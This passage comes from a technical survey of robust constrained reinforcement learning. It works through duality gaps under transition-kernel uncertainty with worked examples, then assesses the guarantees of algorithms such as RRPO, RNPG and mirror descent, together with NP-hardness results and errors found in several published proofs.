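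Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, speed up the search by looking for whole areas of counterexamples instead of single points. They verified regions for systems with two to six state variables, using value networks with two layers of 32 units. For a pendulum, the verified region contained 97% of the states from which the backup policy was in fact safe, but for a pole balanced on a cart it contained 45%. Requiring a formal proof can therefore exclude more than half of the usable region, even for a small system.

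The proof also applies only to the model given to the verifier. Clement and colleagues verified one fixed backup policy on a neural approximation of the system, with no disturbance. They then tested a model racing car in a more realistic simulator, with random obstacles, a steering delay and errors in the perceived free space. The backup policy alone collided in four of five runs, although the verifier had proved it would stay inside the certified region in the simpler model. The complete safety filter, which also braked when the car was about to leave that region, had no collisions in five runs.

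A robust version of the proof would have to check every disturbance in every state. For a robot arm with six state variables and one disturbance on each of its three joints, the verifier would search nine dimensions instead of six. Yang and colleagues note that the computation needed for verification typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

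## When the multiplier and the policy can be swapped

Dual ascent solves a constrained problem in the order $\max_\lambda\min_\pi$, but the designer wants the answer to $\min_\pi\max_\lambda$. With a known kernel and Slater's condition, both orders have the same value. With an uncertain kernel they can differ, even if some policy meets the worst-case limit with room to spare. (Swapping the policy and the kernel is a separate matter, which Grand-Clément's theorem settles for a single cost.)

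The Lagrangian in this section is the one with separate adversaries for the objective and the safety limit.

### Where the proof breaks

The zero-gap proof of Paternain and colleagues requires that, for any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose objective and safety cost are both the weighted averages of theirs. With a single transition kernel, averaging the two policies' occupancy measures produces this third policy. Uncertainty interferes with this construction in two ways.

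One obstacle to proving that the multiplier and the policy can be swapped is that the worst-case kernel changes with the policy. Suppose a robot must enter corridor A or corridor B, one of which is blocked. If it always enters the same corridor, the worst case is a blockage there. The average of the occupancy measures for "always A" and "always B" has the robot stuck in A half the time and in B the other half. No policy produces that average, because a robot that chooses by coin toss sometimes enters the open corridor. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) proves that the set of worst-case occupancy measures can be non-convex, and concludes that the standard proof does not carry over.

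There may be no duality gap even when the proof fails. In the corridor example, no policy attains the average of 4 minutes that the proof requires, but the coin toss does better, at 2 minutes. Uncertainty creates no gap when the agent makes a single decision and Slater's condition holds. Under each kernel, the cost is linear in the action probabilities, so the worst-case cost is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies thus gives a policy whose two worst-case costs are no higher than the averages the proof requires. The delivery robot facing frost and roadworks is such a case. At a multiplier of 150 minutes per slip, its dual and primal values are both 23.5 minutes.

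The other difficulty is that the objective and the constraint can have different worst-case kernels. Each policy then has two occupancy measures, and a policy that matches the average of two other policies' measures under one kernel usually fails to match their average under the other. Over many steps, this can create a duality gap, even if neither worst-case kernel ever changes.

### A machine that must be inspected

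*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* contains the first worked counterexample, with two states and two actions. One can think of it as a machine that is either running or under inspection. At each step, a running machine carries on or requests an inspection. A request succeeds with an unknown probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75. An inspection takes one step and costs 1, and then the machine runs again. The discount factor is 0.5.

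Suppose the rules require at least 0.1 discounted inspections, whatever $q$ is. (In the usual notation, $J_1$ is minus the number of inspections and $b=-0.1$.) If the agent requests an inspection with probability $x$ whenever the machine is running, the expected discounted number of inspections is

$$N(x,q)=\frac{2xq}{2+xq}.$$

This rises with $q$, so the two worst cases are at opposite ends of the range. The inspection requirement is hardest to meet at $q=0.25$, and the bill is highest at $q=0.75$:

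$$\text{inspections guaranteed}=\frac{2x}{8+x},\qquad \text{worst-case cost}=\frac{6x}{8+3x}.$$

The agent must request with probability $x\ge 8/19$, or about 42%, to guarantee 0.1 inspections. The best stationary policy therefore uses $x=8/19$, and its worst-case cost is $3/11\approx0.273$.

For the dual, the Lagrangian is

$$L(x,\lambda)=\frac{6x}{8+3x}+\lambda\left(0.1-\frac{2x}{8+x}\right).$$

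For every $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is smallest either at $x=0$ (never requesting), where it equals $0.1\lambda$, or at $x=1$ (always requesting), where it equals $\frac{6}{11}-\frac{11}{90}\lambda$. The dual function is the lower of these two lines, so it peaks where they cross, at $\lambda^*=27/11$, with a value of $27/110\approx0.245$. The gap is $3/110$, or 10% of the optimum.

Eliminating $x$ shows which step of the proof has failed. The lowest worst-case cost of guaranteeing $g$ inspections is

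$$v(g)=\frac{3g}{1+g},$$

and this curve bends the wrong way. The first inspections cost 3 each, because requests succeed three times as often in the expensive case as in the case that sets the guarantee. Near the most that the agent can guarantee, $g=2/9$, an extra inspection costs only about 2. The reason is that a machine under inspection can't request another one, which holds the number down most when requests usually succeed. The dual value lies on the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, and that line passes underneath it.

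The two occupancy measures lead to the same conclusion. We average the occupancies of "never request" and "always request" with weights of 55% and 45%. The stationary policy with this averaged occupancy requests with probability 42.1% if $q=0.25$ and 37.3% if $q=0.75$, so no single stationary policy matches the average for both values of $q$.

The size of the gap depends on how uncertain $q$ is. If $q$ lies between $\underline q$ and $\bar q$, the gap as a share of the optimum is largest for very small requirements, where it approaches

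$$\frac{\gamma(\bar q-\underline q)}{1+\gamma\bar q}.$$

For the machine this is 18%, and setting $\gamma$ to 0.99 raises it to 28%. With $\gamma=0.5$, narrowing the range to between 0.45 and 0.55 cuts it to 4%. So a designer who is fairly sure of the kernel may lose little by ignoring the gap, at least in this example.

The paper's numerical example uses the same probabilities but requires 1 inspection instead of 0.1. No policy can meet that requirement, since even an agent that always requests can guarantee only $2/9$. The reported gap of $21/22$ also has the wrong sign, because it puts the best achievable reward above its dual bound, which violates weak duality. The theorem still holds, since the paper's formulas are correct for requirements that some policy can meet, and at 0.1 they give a gap of $3/110$ with the right sign.

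### What a learner does at the best multiplier

At $\lambda^*=27/11$, "never request" and "always request" have the same Lagrangian value. "Never request" is unsafe, and "always request" has a worst-case cost of $6/11$, twice as much as necessary. The optimal policy has a higher Lagrangian value than either, so minimising the Lagrangian will not find it.

Adjusting the multiplier doesn't help. At a multiplier of about 2.48, the slope of the Lagrangian is zero at the optimal policy, but that policy is a local maximum rather than a minimum. A learner that lowers the Lagrangian in small steps moves away from the optimal policy, towards whichever extreme is downhill from its starting point.

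Dual ascent with an exact minimiser therefore switches back and forth between two policies. When the multiplier is below $27/11$, the agent never requests and falls 0.1 short of the requirement, so the multiplier rises. When the multiplier is above $27/11$, the agent always requests and exceeds the requirement by about 0.122, so the multiplier falls. With small steps, the agent uses the always-request policy in about 45% of rounds.

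If the policy also changes gradually, the swings get wider. Never requesting and always requesting are both local minima for any multiplier between about 2.01 and 3. An agent that never requests will not start until the multiplier reaches 3. It then always requests until the multiplier has dropped to about 2.01. Its final policy depends on when the designer stops training.

The delivery robot's dual ascent also jumped, but there the designer could replace the jumping with one stationary policy that had the same average costs. No such policy exists for the machine. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* notes that a positive duality gap does not rule out that some primal-dual algorithm still converges to the optimal policy. The gap does remove the usual reason to expect convergence, and several newer algorithms avoid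 the dual altogether.

### Mixed policies as a repair

Zhang and colleagues restore strong duality by enlarging the set of policies to include mixtures of deterministic policies. They define the worst-case cost of a mixture as the weighted average of its members' worst-case costs. By this definition, mixing two policies averages both of their costs, which is the property the proof needs. It makes $v$ convex, so the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition.

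For the machine, the agent can use the always-request policy in 45% of episodes and the never-request policy in the rest. This guarantees $0.45\times\frac29=0.1$ inspections at a worst-case cost of $0.45\times\frac{6}{11}=27/110$, which is the dual value. Allowing mixtures therefore lowers the primal value to the dual value. The dual value stays the same because no mixture can have a lower Lagrangian value than its best member.

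The definition of worst-case cost is cautious because it lets the adversary see which policy the agent has drawn before choosing a kernel. If the adversary must commit to a kernel before the draw, the true worst-case cost is no higher than the defined one and can be lower. In the corridors, an even mixture of "enter A" and "enter B" has a worst-case cost of 4 minutes by this definition, but 2 minutes if the adversary places the blockage in advance. The machine has the same worst-case costs in both cases.

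*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* objects that the repair redefines the problem, since the classical version asks for one policy that chooses its actions at random in each state. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, object that the policy class grows with training, because the returned policy is an ensemble of everything learned so far. In the car-racing experiment of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the returned policy was an even mixture of 25 policies. This growth seems to come more from the training method than from the repair itself, because with one safety limit an optimal mixture needs at most two policies, as the machine example shows.

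A more serious problem is that the dual function is hard to compute. With two worst-case kernels, minimising the Lagrangian for a fixed $\lambda$ is no longer an ordinary MDP. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for general uncertainty sets, no Bellman-style update can both converge to a policy's Lagrangian value at the usual rate $\gamma$ and let the agent pick its best action one state at a time. So mixed policies close the gap but don't give an efficient way to find the policies to mix. Contamination sets with a suitable fail state are an exception because they have a single worst-case kernel.

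### The gap comes from forgetting

A mixed policy is equivalent to a policy with a little memory. The machine's agent could get the same result by requesting with probability 45% at the first step and then repeating that first decision forever. The duality gap therefore comes from requiring the policy to be stationary.

When a problem has only a constraint or only a robust objective, there is usually an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, prove that there may be no such policy when a problem has both, even with rectangular uncertainty sets. The best action can then depend on how much of the constraint's requirement the agent has already met, which the current state does not include.

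The machine illustrates this too. Suppose the agent requests until one inspection succeeds and then never requests again. This guarantees 0.2 inspections and costs at most $3/7$. Using this rule in half of all episodes, and never requesting in the others, meets the requirement for $3/14$, which is less than the mixture of stationary policies costs:

| Policy | Inspections guaranteed | Worst-case cost |
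| --- | --- | --- |
| Never request | 0 | 0 |
| Always request | 0.222 | 0.545 |
| Request with probability 8/19 | 0.100 | 0.273 |
| Always request, in 45% of episodes | 0.100 | 0.245 |
| Request until one succeeds, in 50% of episodes | 0.100 | 0.214 |

Stopping after a success saves most when requests succeed easily, which is exactly the expensive case.

A drawback of giving the policy memory is that its worst case can then depend on whether the adversary has memory too. With a rectangular set, a changing kernel is no worse than a fixed one for a stationary policy, but Ganguly and Ghosh show that it can be worse for a policy with memory. They give a policy that exactly meets its limit against a fixed kernel but breaks it against a changing one.

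A variant of the machine with $\gamma=0.99$ shows how. Suppose the agent stops requesting forever if its first request succeeds, but otherwise requests at every step. If $q$ is fixed, its worst value is 0.75, and the agent gets about 11.3 discounted inspections. An adversary that can change $q$ sets it to 0.75 for the first request, so that the agent probably stops, and lowers it to 0.25 if the agent continues. This reduces the discounted inspections to about 5.7. A designer who requires 10 would need to know which adversary is realistic. Ganguly and Ghosh choose the changing one, which is the safer assumption because any limit that holds against it also holds for every fixed kernel in the set.

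### Safety on average over episodes

Whether the cheaper policy for the machine is as safe depends on the purpose of the inspection requirement. If an operator runs a large fleet and only the total number of inspections matters, the mixture of "always" and "never" delivers the guaranteed total for 10% less than the best stationary policy. If each machine should be inspected, the mixture is a bad choice, because with one machine per episode, it never requests an inspection for 55% of the machines, however long they run. The stationary policy eventually inspects every machine that keeps running.

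Mixing stationary policies lowers the cost only if at least one of them violates the limit by itself. Each stationary policy that meets the limit has a cost of at least $3/11$, so any average of such policies does too. The entire 10% reduction comes from the episodes in which nobody asks for an inspection.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that individual policies in the mixture may break the constraint, and that mixing can produce high variance. The variance matters when an operator has few episodes, because the actual proportions may then be far from 45% and 55%. An operator who draws a policy once and installs it permanently has a 55% chance of getting one that never meets the requirement.

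Ganguly and Ghosh make a related point about randomising in the middle of an episode. An agent can mix a risky action with a safe one to keep the average within the limit, but this only moves the violation to the branch where it takes the risky action. They also consider the much stricter requirement that the limit hold on every trajectory the adversary can produce. Randomising then brings no advantage. If the agent keeps track of how much of the requirement remains, some deterministic policy is optimal.

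No policy for the machine can satisfy that version, because any request may fail and a long enough run of failures leaves too little discounted time to reach 0.1. Ganguly and Ghosh note a similar difficulty with uncertainty sets that let the adversary move the agent to any state, since one state with too low an achievable value can then make the requirement impossible to meet. A limit on every trajectory is therefore often too strict to satisfy, even though the expected limit is too weak for some purposes.

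### A gap without any uncertainty

Some safety requirements limit the highest cost at any moment of an episode instead of the total cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a requirement can break strong duality even when the kernel is known exactly. It also notes that earlier methods put a Lagrange multiplier on the peak cost without showing that strong duality holds.

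Their example has one working state and an end state, with $\gamma=0.9$. At each step the agent either continues, which earns 8 and has a safety cost of 0.5, or stops, which earns 4, has no safety cost and ends the episode. The expected peak safety cost must be at most 0.4.

1. **Costs.** If the agent stops with probability $p$ at each step, then
$$J_0(p)=-\frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p},\qquad \text{expected peak}=\frac{1-p}{2}.$$
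The peak is 0.5 as soon as the agent continues once, and it continues at the first step with probability $1-p$.

2. **Primal.** The limit requires $p\ge0.2$. Since stopping sooner always earns less, the best choice is $p=0.2$, with $J_0=-180/7\approx-25.7$.

3. **Dual.** The Lagrangian is $J_0(p)+\lambda\left(\frac{1-p}{2}-0.4\right)$. It is concave in $p$, so its minimum is at one of the extremes. Always continuing gives $-80+0.1\lambda$, and stopping at once gives $-4-0.4\lambda$. The lines cross at $\lambda=152$, where the dual value is $-64.8$.

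The gap is about 39.1, which is larger than everything the best stationary policy earns. Slater's condition holds, because an agent that stops at once has a peak of zero. (The printed proof has a sign error in the Lagrangian that makes the multiplier $-152$, but both optimal values are right.)

The gap arises because only the first decision affects safety, but a stationary policy must use the same stopping probability at every step. Continuing once raises the peak to 0.5, and continuing again raises it no further. The stationary policy still stops with probability 20% at every later step, which loses most of its earnings without lowering the peak. An agent with memory can stop with probability 20% at the first step and otherwise continue forever. Its expected peak is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, and it earns $0.2\times4+0.8\times80=64.8$. This equals the dual value, so a mixed policy closes this gap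 as well.

Averaging occupancy measures fails here because the peak is not a sum of costs. The stationary policy with the same occupancy as the mixture stops with probability $1/41$ at each step. It also earns 64.8, but its expected peak is 0.488. Instead of mixing, one can add the worst safety cost so far to the state. The agent can then tell whether it has already continued, and a stationary policy on this larger state reaches 64.8.

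The limit in the example applies only to the expected peak, although Mukhopadhyay and colleagues motivate peak limits by cases in which a single large violation is catastrophic. Under the best stationary policy, 80% of episodes peak at 0.5, above the nominal limit of 0.4. To keep every episode within 0.4, the agent would have to stop immediately and earn 4.

The recursion that defines their constraint can also understate the expected peak in a random environment, because it takes the larger of the present cost and the average later peak. Suppose the present safety cost is 0.5 and the later peak is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half of the episodes then peak at 0.5 and half at 1, so the true expected peak is 0.75. Ignoring discounting, the recursion gives 0.5, because the present cost and the average later peak are both 0.5. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues claim that their constraint is equivalent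 to a limit on every trajectory only in the deterministic case.

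## Algorithms, and which of their guarantees stand

Without strong duality, the best multiplier no longer leads to the best policy. Between 2022 and 2025 researchers proposed several algorithms for robust constrained MDPs, some of which do not use a multiplier, and most came with a proof of convergence. One of the strongest proofs was wrong, and in April 2026 its lead author and others showed that no fast algorithm can solve the general problem, even approximately, unless P = NP. The remaining guarantees require a small uncertainty set, restrictive assumptions or a weaker standard of comparison.

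### What each policy step lowers

All these algorithms use a routine that evaluates a policy's worst case. For each cost $i$, it finds the worst kernel and the value $Q_i(s,a)$, which is the expected cost under that kernel of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A typical policy step then shifts probability towards actions with low values:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta Q(s,a)}.$$

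Some methods instead subtract a multiple of the gradient and move to the nearest valid policy. The more important difference is which cost the step lowers:

| Method | The policy step lowers | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust primal-dual descent | $J_0+\lambda J_1$, each with its own worst kernel | The multiplier $\lambda$ |
| Switching (RRPO) | $J_1$ if the policy breaks the limit, otherwise $J_0$ | The best $J_0$ recorded so far |
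| Epigraph form | The larger of $J_0-y$ and $J_1-b$ | The budget $y$, by bisection |
| Single maximum (RNPG) | The larger of $J_0/M$ and $J_1-b+\xi$ | Nothing |
| Mirror descent | $J_0+\lambda J_1$, with one shared kernel | The kernel and $\lambda$ |

Here $J_0$ and $J_1$ are worst-case costs, except in the last row.

Robust primal-dual descent (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) is dual ascent with worst-case costs in both the Lagrangian and the multiplier update. Bossens and Nitanda list its guarantee as local convergence for contamination sets, which means the method approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement. That point may be far from the best policy.

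*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* removes the multiplier. Its algorithm, RRPO, adapts a switching method for known kernels called CRPO. If $J_1$ exceeds $b$ by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the next step lowers $J_1$. Otherwise the step lowers $J_0$, until $J_0$ is within $\delta$ of the best value recorded so far. The algorithm then records the policy and updates that value. (The main pseudocode takes no policy step after recording, so it would record the same policy forever. A working version must continue to lower $J_0$.)

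The epigraph method, due to Kitamura and colleagues, turns the objective into a second constraint. It fixes a budget $y$ for $J_0$ and asks whether any policy can meet both the budget and the safety limit:

$$\min_\pi\,\max\{J_0(\pi)-y,\;J_1(\pi)-b\}\;\le\;0\,?$$

If the answer is yes, the budget can be lower, and if no, it must be higher. Halving the range ten times narrows it from 10 to about 0.01.

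For the inspected machine from the previous section, the smallest achievable maximum is about 0.0065 with a budget of 0.25, so that budget is too low. With a budget of 0.30 it is about −0.008, so that budget is high enough. Bisection converges to $3/11\approx0.273$, the optimum among stationary policies, which minimising the Lagrangian could not find. It works because raising the probability of a request always raises $J_0$ and lowers $J_1$, so the larger of the two has only one minimum. Problems with more than one adjustable probability need not have this property.

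Bisection is expensive, because every new budget requires another minimisation. It is also fragile. Ganguly and colleagues point out that it may fail when the evaluation is noisy: one wrong answer can discard the half of the range that contains the optimum. Their own method, RNPG, replaces the search with a single problem:

$$\min_\pi\,\max\{J_0(\pi)/M,\;J_1(\pi)-b+\xi\}.$$

The constant $M$ is large enough that any substantial violation outweighs the objective. The margin $\xi$ is necessary because $J_0/M$ is positive, so without a margin the two terms are equal where $J_1$ slightly exceeds the limit. With a known slip rate of 4%, $M=20{,}000$ and no margin, the delivery robot takes the footbridge on 27.2% of trips and slips on 1.09% of all trips, just above the 1% limit. A margin of 0.2 percentage points reduces these figures to 22.2% and 0.89%, and the average trip then takes 17.8 minutes.

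### When the gradients cancel

With a known transition kernel and a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is the cost of an ordinary MDP, so gradient descent on it cannot get stuck at a bad policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state. Gradient descent can get stuck when the objective and the safety cost have different worst-case kernels, because their gradients then come from different environments.

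Suppose the machine's multiplier is 2.8 and the agent never requests an inspection. A small increase in the request probability raises the worst-case cost at a rate of 0.75 and lowers the safety term at a rate of $2.8\times0.25=0.70$. The Lagrangian therefore rises at a rate of 0.05, so a gradient step leaves the policy where it is, with a Lagrangian of 0.28, even though always requesting would give 0.20.

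Kitamura and colleagues prove that this conflict can occur at the best multiplier. For every discount factor, they construct a problem with two kernels in which a policy is better than all its neighbours but exceeds the minimum of the Lagrangian by at least

$$\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 1.7, in a problem where neither cost can exceed 10. A primal-dual method can therefore fail even if the duality gap is zero.

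Greedy policy improvement has the same weakness. In an ordinary MDP, a policy is optimal if it can't be improved by changing the action in a single state and then returning to the old policy. Zhang and colleagues' negative result on Bellman-style updates rules out this test for the two-kernel Lagrangian. In the machine example, requesting once and then never again costs up to 0.375 and guarantees 0.125 inspections, which are worth only 0.35 at a multiplier of 2.8. The first request is worthwhile only if the agent also changes what it does later, so a greedy agent keeps the policy of never requesting, although always requesting is better.

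### The withdrawn guarantee

The epigraph form was supposed to avoid this conflict, because each step follows the gradient of only one term. Kitamura and colleagues presented an algorithm based on it as the first guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP. They claimed that the number of robust evaluations needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grew roughly like $1/\varepsilon^4$. An erratum has since withdrawn this main result, but not the result on gradient conflict.

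When several kernels or costs are equally bad for a policy, descent can follow any weighted average of their gradients. The proof showed that each gradient separately would reveal a possible improvement, but it mistakenly assumed the same for every average. Slopes of 1 and −1 average to zero, so the conflict returns wherever two worst cases tie.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura et al.) shows that the error cannot be repaired for general uncertainty sets. The paper also finds a separate mistake in an earlier proof, by Qiuhao Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), of a similar claim for robust MDPs without safety limits. The counterexample also has no safety limit, and has only three states, two actions and two kernels.

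One can picture the states as a left room, a right room and a flooded corridor. Leaving the corridor costs 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The agent starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the corridor with probability 0.1. Under the first kernel, the moves are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the left room | Stay in the left room | Enter the corridor, then the right room |
| From the right room | Go straight to the left room | Stay in the right room |

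The second kernel swaps the two rooms. An agent that always takes action 1 incurs a cost only if it starts in the corridor, so its expected cost is 0.1 under both kernels. An agent that always takes action 2 also incurs a cost for one trip through the corridor if it starts in the wrong room, so its expected cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$.

The second policy is worse, but every small change to it raises its worst-case cost. Suppose the agent switches to action 1 on 1% of its decisions in the left room. Under the first kernel this helps a little, because the agent sometimes puts off entering the corridor. Under the second kernel, the agent would otherwise have stayed in the left room forever, but each switch now takes it to the right room, and it has to come back through the corridor. The worst-case cost rises from 0.505 to about 0.577. If the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2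 in both rooms, the cost is about 1.94. To get from 0.505 to 0.1 by small steps, descent would first have to increase the cost. The paper proves that with a small enough step size $\eta$, an agent starting from the second policy never changes any action probability by more than $3\eta$.

### Why no fast method should be expected

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* also proves that finding a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a finite list of kernels, so a different algorithm might not escape such traps efficiently. Earlier results showed that evaluating a policy could be hard. Here evaluation is easy, since one can check each kernel in turn, and the difficulty lies in choosing the policy.

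The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a robust MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", can all be satisfied by one assignment of true and false to the variables.

1. There is one kernel for each clause. It takes the agent from the start to the state for that clause.
2. The agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to the state for that variable.
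3. There it chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies the clause, the agent pays nothing. Otherwise it pays 1 at every later step.

A stationary policy must act the same way in a variable's state whichever clause the agent came from, so it amounts to an assignment of truth values. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy has zero cost under every kernel. If it is not, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least $\gamma^3/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is half the maximum possible cost. An algorithm that reliably got within less than this amount of the minimum worst-case cost would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

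This list of kernels is not rectangular. The second proof uses an (s,a)-rectangular set and many safety limits, one for each clause. It arranges the costs so that the worst kernel for each limit leads to that limit's clause. Even deciding whether any stationary policy meets all the limits is then NP-hard. If the puzzle has no solution, every policy breaks some limit by at least $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$, or about 0.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. The problem stays NP-hard when slack is required, as in Slater's condition, because loosening every limit by half of that amount gives solvable puzzles a slack of about 0.18 and leaves the others infeasible.

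The number of kernels or safety limits in these proofs grows with the puzzle, so neither proof settles the case of two kernels or of a rectangular set with a single safety limit. Most of the examples here use a single limit. Both proofs also depend on the agent forgetting where it has been. An agent that remembered the clause could give "x" one value for one clause and the opposite value for another, and so satisfy every clause separately.

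The paper also identifies two conditions under which descent works, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. For each policy, either there must be only one worst kernel, or one of the worst cases must have the highest $Q$-value for every state and action. The first condition covers problems with a known kernel and uncertain costs, and therefore the epigraph form of an ordinary constrained MDP. It also covers some problems in which the adversary is penalized for departing from the nominal kernel. The second covers problems with (s,a)-rectangular or r-rectangular uncertainty sets and no safety limit. A robust constrained problem generally meets neither condition, because $J_0-y$ and $J_1-b$ can tie under different kernels.

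The number of steps needed for the restored guarantee again grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, but the bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$. At $\gamma=0.9$ that factor alone is $10^{18}$, so the result proves that descent eventually succeeds but is no help in estimating how long it takes.

### RRPO and the size of the uncertainty set

RRPO's theorem avoids the hardness result by accepting an error that grows with the uncertainty set. Let $c$ be the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two kernels at the same state and action. The theorem assumes that the evaluation error is of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ iterations, and that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed frequency under its worst kernel. With a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$, the returned policy satisfies

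$$\mathbb E\big[J_0(\pi_{\text{out}})\big]-p^*\le O\!\left(\tfrac1{\sqrt T}\right)+O(c),\qquad J_1(\pi_{\text{out}})-b\le\delta=O\!\left(\tfrac1{\sqrt T}\right)+O(c).$$

The terms in $c$ do not shrink with more training, and the second one loosens the safety limit. The first version of *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* omitted them because it used a bound that fails when a certain quantity is negative. Public discussion during peer review exposed the error, and the published version corrects it. The published version still compares RRPO's rate with the epigraph method's $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate, but this comparison means little now that the epigraph result has been withdrawn.

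The constant in front of $c$ matters a great deal. The proof requires a tolerance $\delta$ larger than

$$\frac{2\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c,$$

where $\ell$ measures how strongly a change of kernel affects the states the agent visits. The footbridge's slip rates of 4% in dry weather and 10% in frost differ by $c=0.06$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\ell=1$, the tolerance would have to exceed 1,200. If the safety cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a total above 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. RRPO may still do well in such a problem, but the proof supports it only when the kernels are almost identical or the horizon is short. In the hard instances built from logic puzzles, $c=1$, so the theorem and the hardness result don't conflict.

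### The assumptions behind the single maximum

RNPG has a stronger theoretical guarantee. Ganguly and colleagues prove that it returns a policy that is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum and fully respects the safety limit, after a number of iterations that grows like $1/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$. The problem it solves belongs to the class that the 2026 paper proves hard, so the proof's three assumptions must exclude the hard cases.

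The theorem assumes that the optimal policy keeps the limit with a known margin $\xi$. This is stronger than Slater's condition, which requires only that some policy have a margin. Optimal policies usually use their whole allowance, as the delivery robot's does, so the assumption fails in most problems where the limit matters. However, the proof works for any policy with margin $\xi$, optimal or not, so RNPG's result is about as good as the best such policy. This guarantee is useful but weaker than the theorem as stated. If the margin is unknown, a second theorem allows a violation of up to $\epsilon$, and the number of iterations required grows like $1/\epsilon^4$.

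The kernels must also satisfy $\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ for some $\beta<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this means no transition may be more than about 1% likelier, in relative terms, than in the nominal kernel. A nominal slip rate of 4% could rise only to 4.04%, too small an increase to represent frost. This is much stricter than the explanation Ganguly and colleagues give, which is that the nominal kernel should not miss any outcome the true one allows. The number of iterations also grows like $1/(1-\beta)^2$, and $\beta$ must exceed $\gamma$ to allow any uncertainty. The experiments did not enforce this bound on the kernels, so they do not test the theorem under its own conditions.

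Finally, a single policy must minimise the larger of the two terms from every starting state. The inspected machine violates this condition. If it starts in the running state, the agent must sometimes request an inspection, but if it starts under inspection, it has already met the requirement of 0.1 and the best policy is never to request another. Problems with safety limits often violate the condition too, because the care an agent still needs to take depends on where it starts.

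The last two assumptions each rule out the hard instances. Their kernels send the agent to entirely different states, so no nominal kernel can stay close to all of them when there are many clauses. And if a variable appears as true in one clause and as false in another, the best policy starting from that variable's state is a coin toss, whereas solving the puzzle requires a definite choice. The first assumption doesn't rule out the hard instances, since they can have slack. RNPG's theorem therefore doesn't contradict the hardness result, but it covers far fewer problems than its headline suggests. The RNPG paper predates the hardness result, and its 2025 text has no correction.

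### Mirror descent with a shared kernel

Bossens and Nitanda return to the multiplier, but use one kernel for both costs. Each round has three parts. Several policy steps lower $J_0+\lambda J_1$ under the current kernel, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. Several kernel steps then raise the same sum while staying inside the uncertainty set. Finally, the multiplier changes according to the measured violation:

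$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{-\eta\,(J_1-b),\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_1-b)\}.$$

For a fixed multiplier, this is a robust MDP with the single cost $c_0+\lambda c_1$. Dynamic programming can solve it when the uncertainty set is rectangular, so the hardness result doesn't apply to this part of the method. Bossens and Nitanda claim that the error falls as $1/T$ with exact evaluations and as $1/T^{1/3}$ with $T$ samples.

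The difficulty lies in the step from a good Lagrangian to a good constrained policy. The paper takes a zero duality gap from Slater's condition. The inspected machine meets that condition and has a convex rectangular set, and yet it has a gap. Sharing a kernel makes the gap larger. Under any single kernel, an inspection costs 1 and reduces the shortfall by 1, so the dual value is only 0.1, compared with a true optimum of 0.273. (The paper also assumes that every state can be the starting state. Giving the machine a tiny chance of starting under inspection would satisfy this and hardly change the gap.)

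The proof of the $1/T$ rate also has a weak step. It applies the known rate for ordinary gradient descent to a hypothetical run of that method, under one fixed kernel, that ends at the same policy as the robust algorithm. But a run of any length can be constructed to end at any policy, so if the constant in the rate were the same for all these runs, every policy would be optimal. The constant must therefore depend on the run, and the proof does not bound it across runs. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, other proofs establish that descent finds the best policy for a fixed multiplier. For s-rectangular sets, which the paper also covers, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* lists the convergence of subgradient descent as an open problem and conjectures that it does converge.

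### How much data the methods need

In an iteration count, each worst-case evaluation counts as one operation. When the agent has to estimate these values from a simulator, an evaluation with error $\epsilon$ typically needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. RRPO's $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations therefore require about $1/\epsilon^4$ samples, and the error in $c$ still remains. RNPG's total also grows like $1/\epsilon^4$ when the margin is known.

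Ganguly and Ghosh obtain a better rate by changing both the policy class and the standard of comparison. Their algorithm, RCVI, works on episodes of $H$ steps. It adds the remaining safety allowance to the state and works backwards from the last step. For each state and remaining allowance, it solves a small linear program that chooses action probabilities for the best worst-case performance, subject to one safety constraint. The number of simulator samples it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

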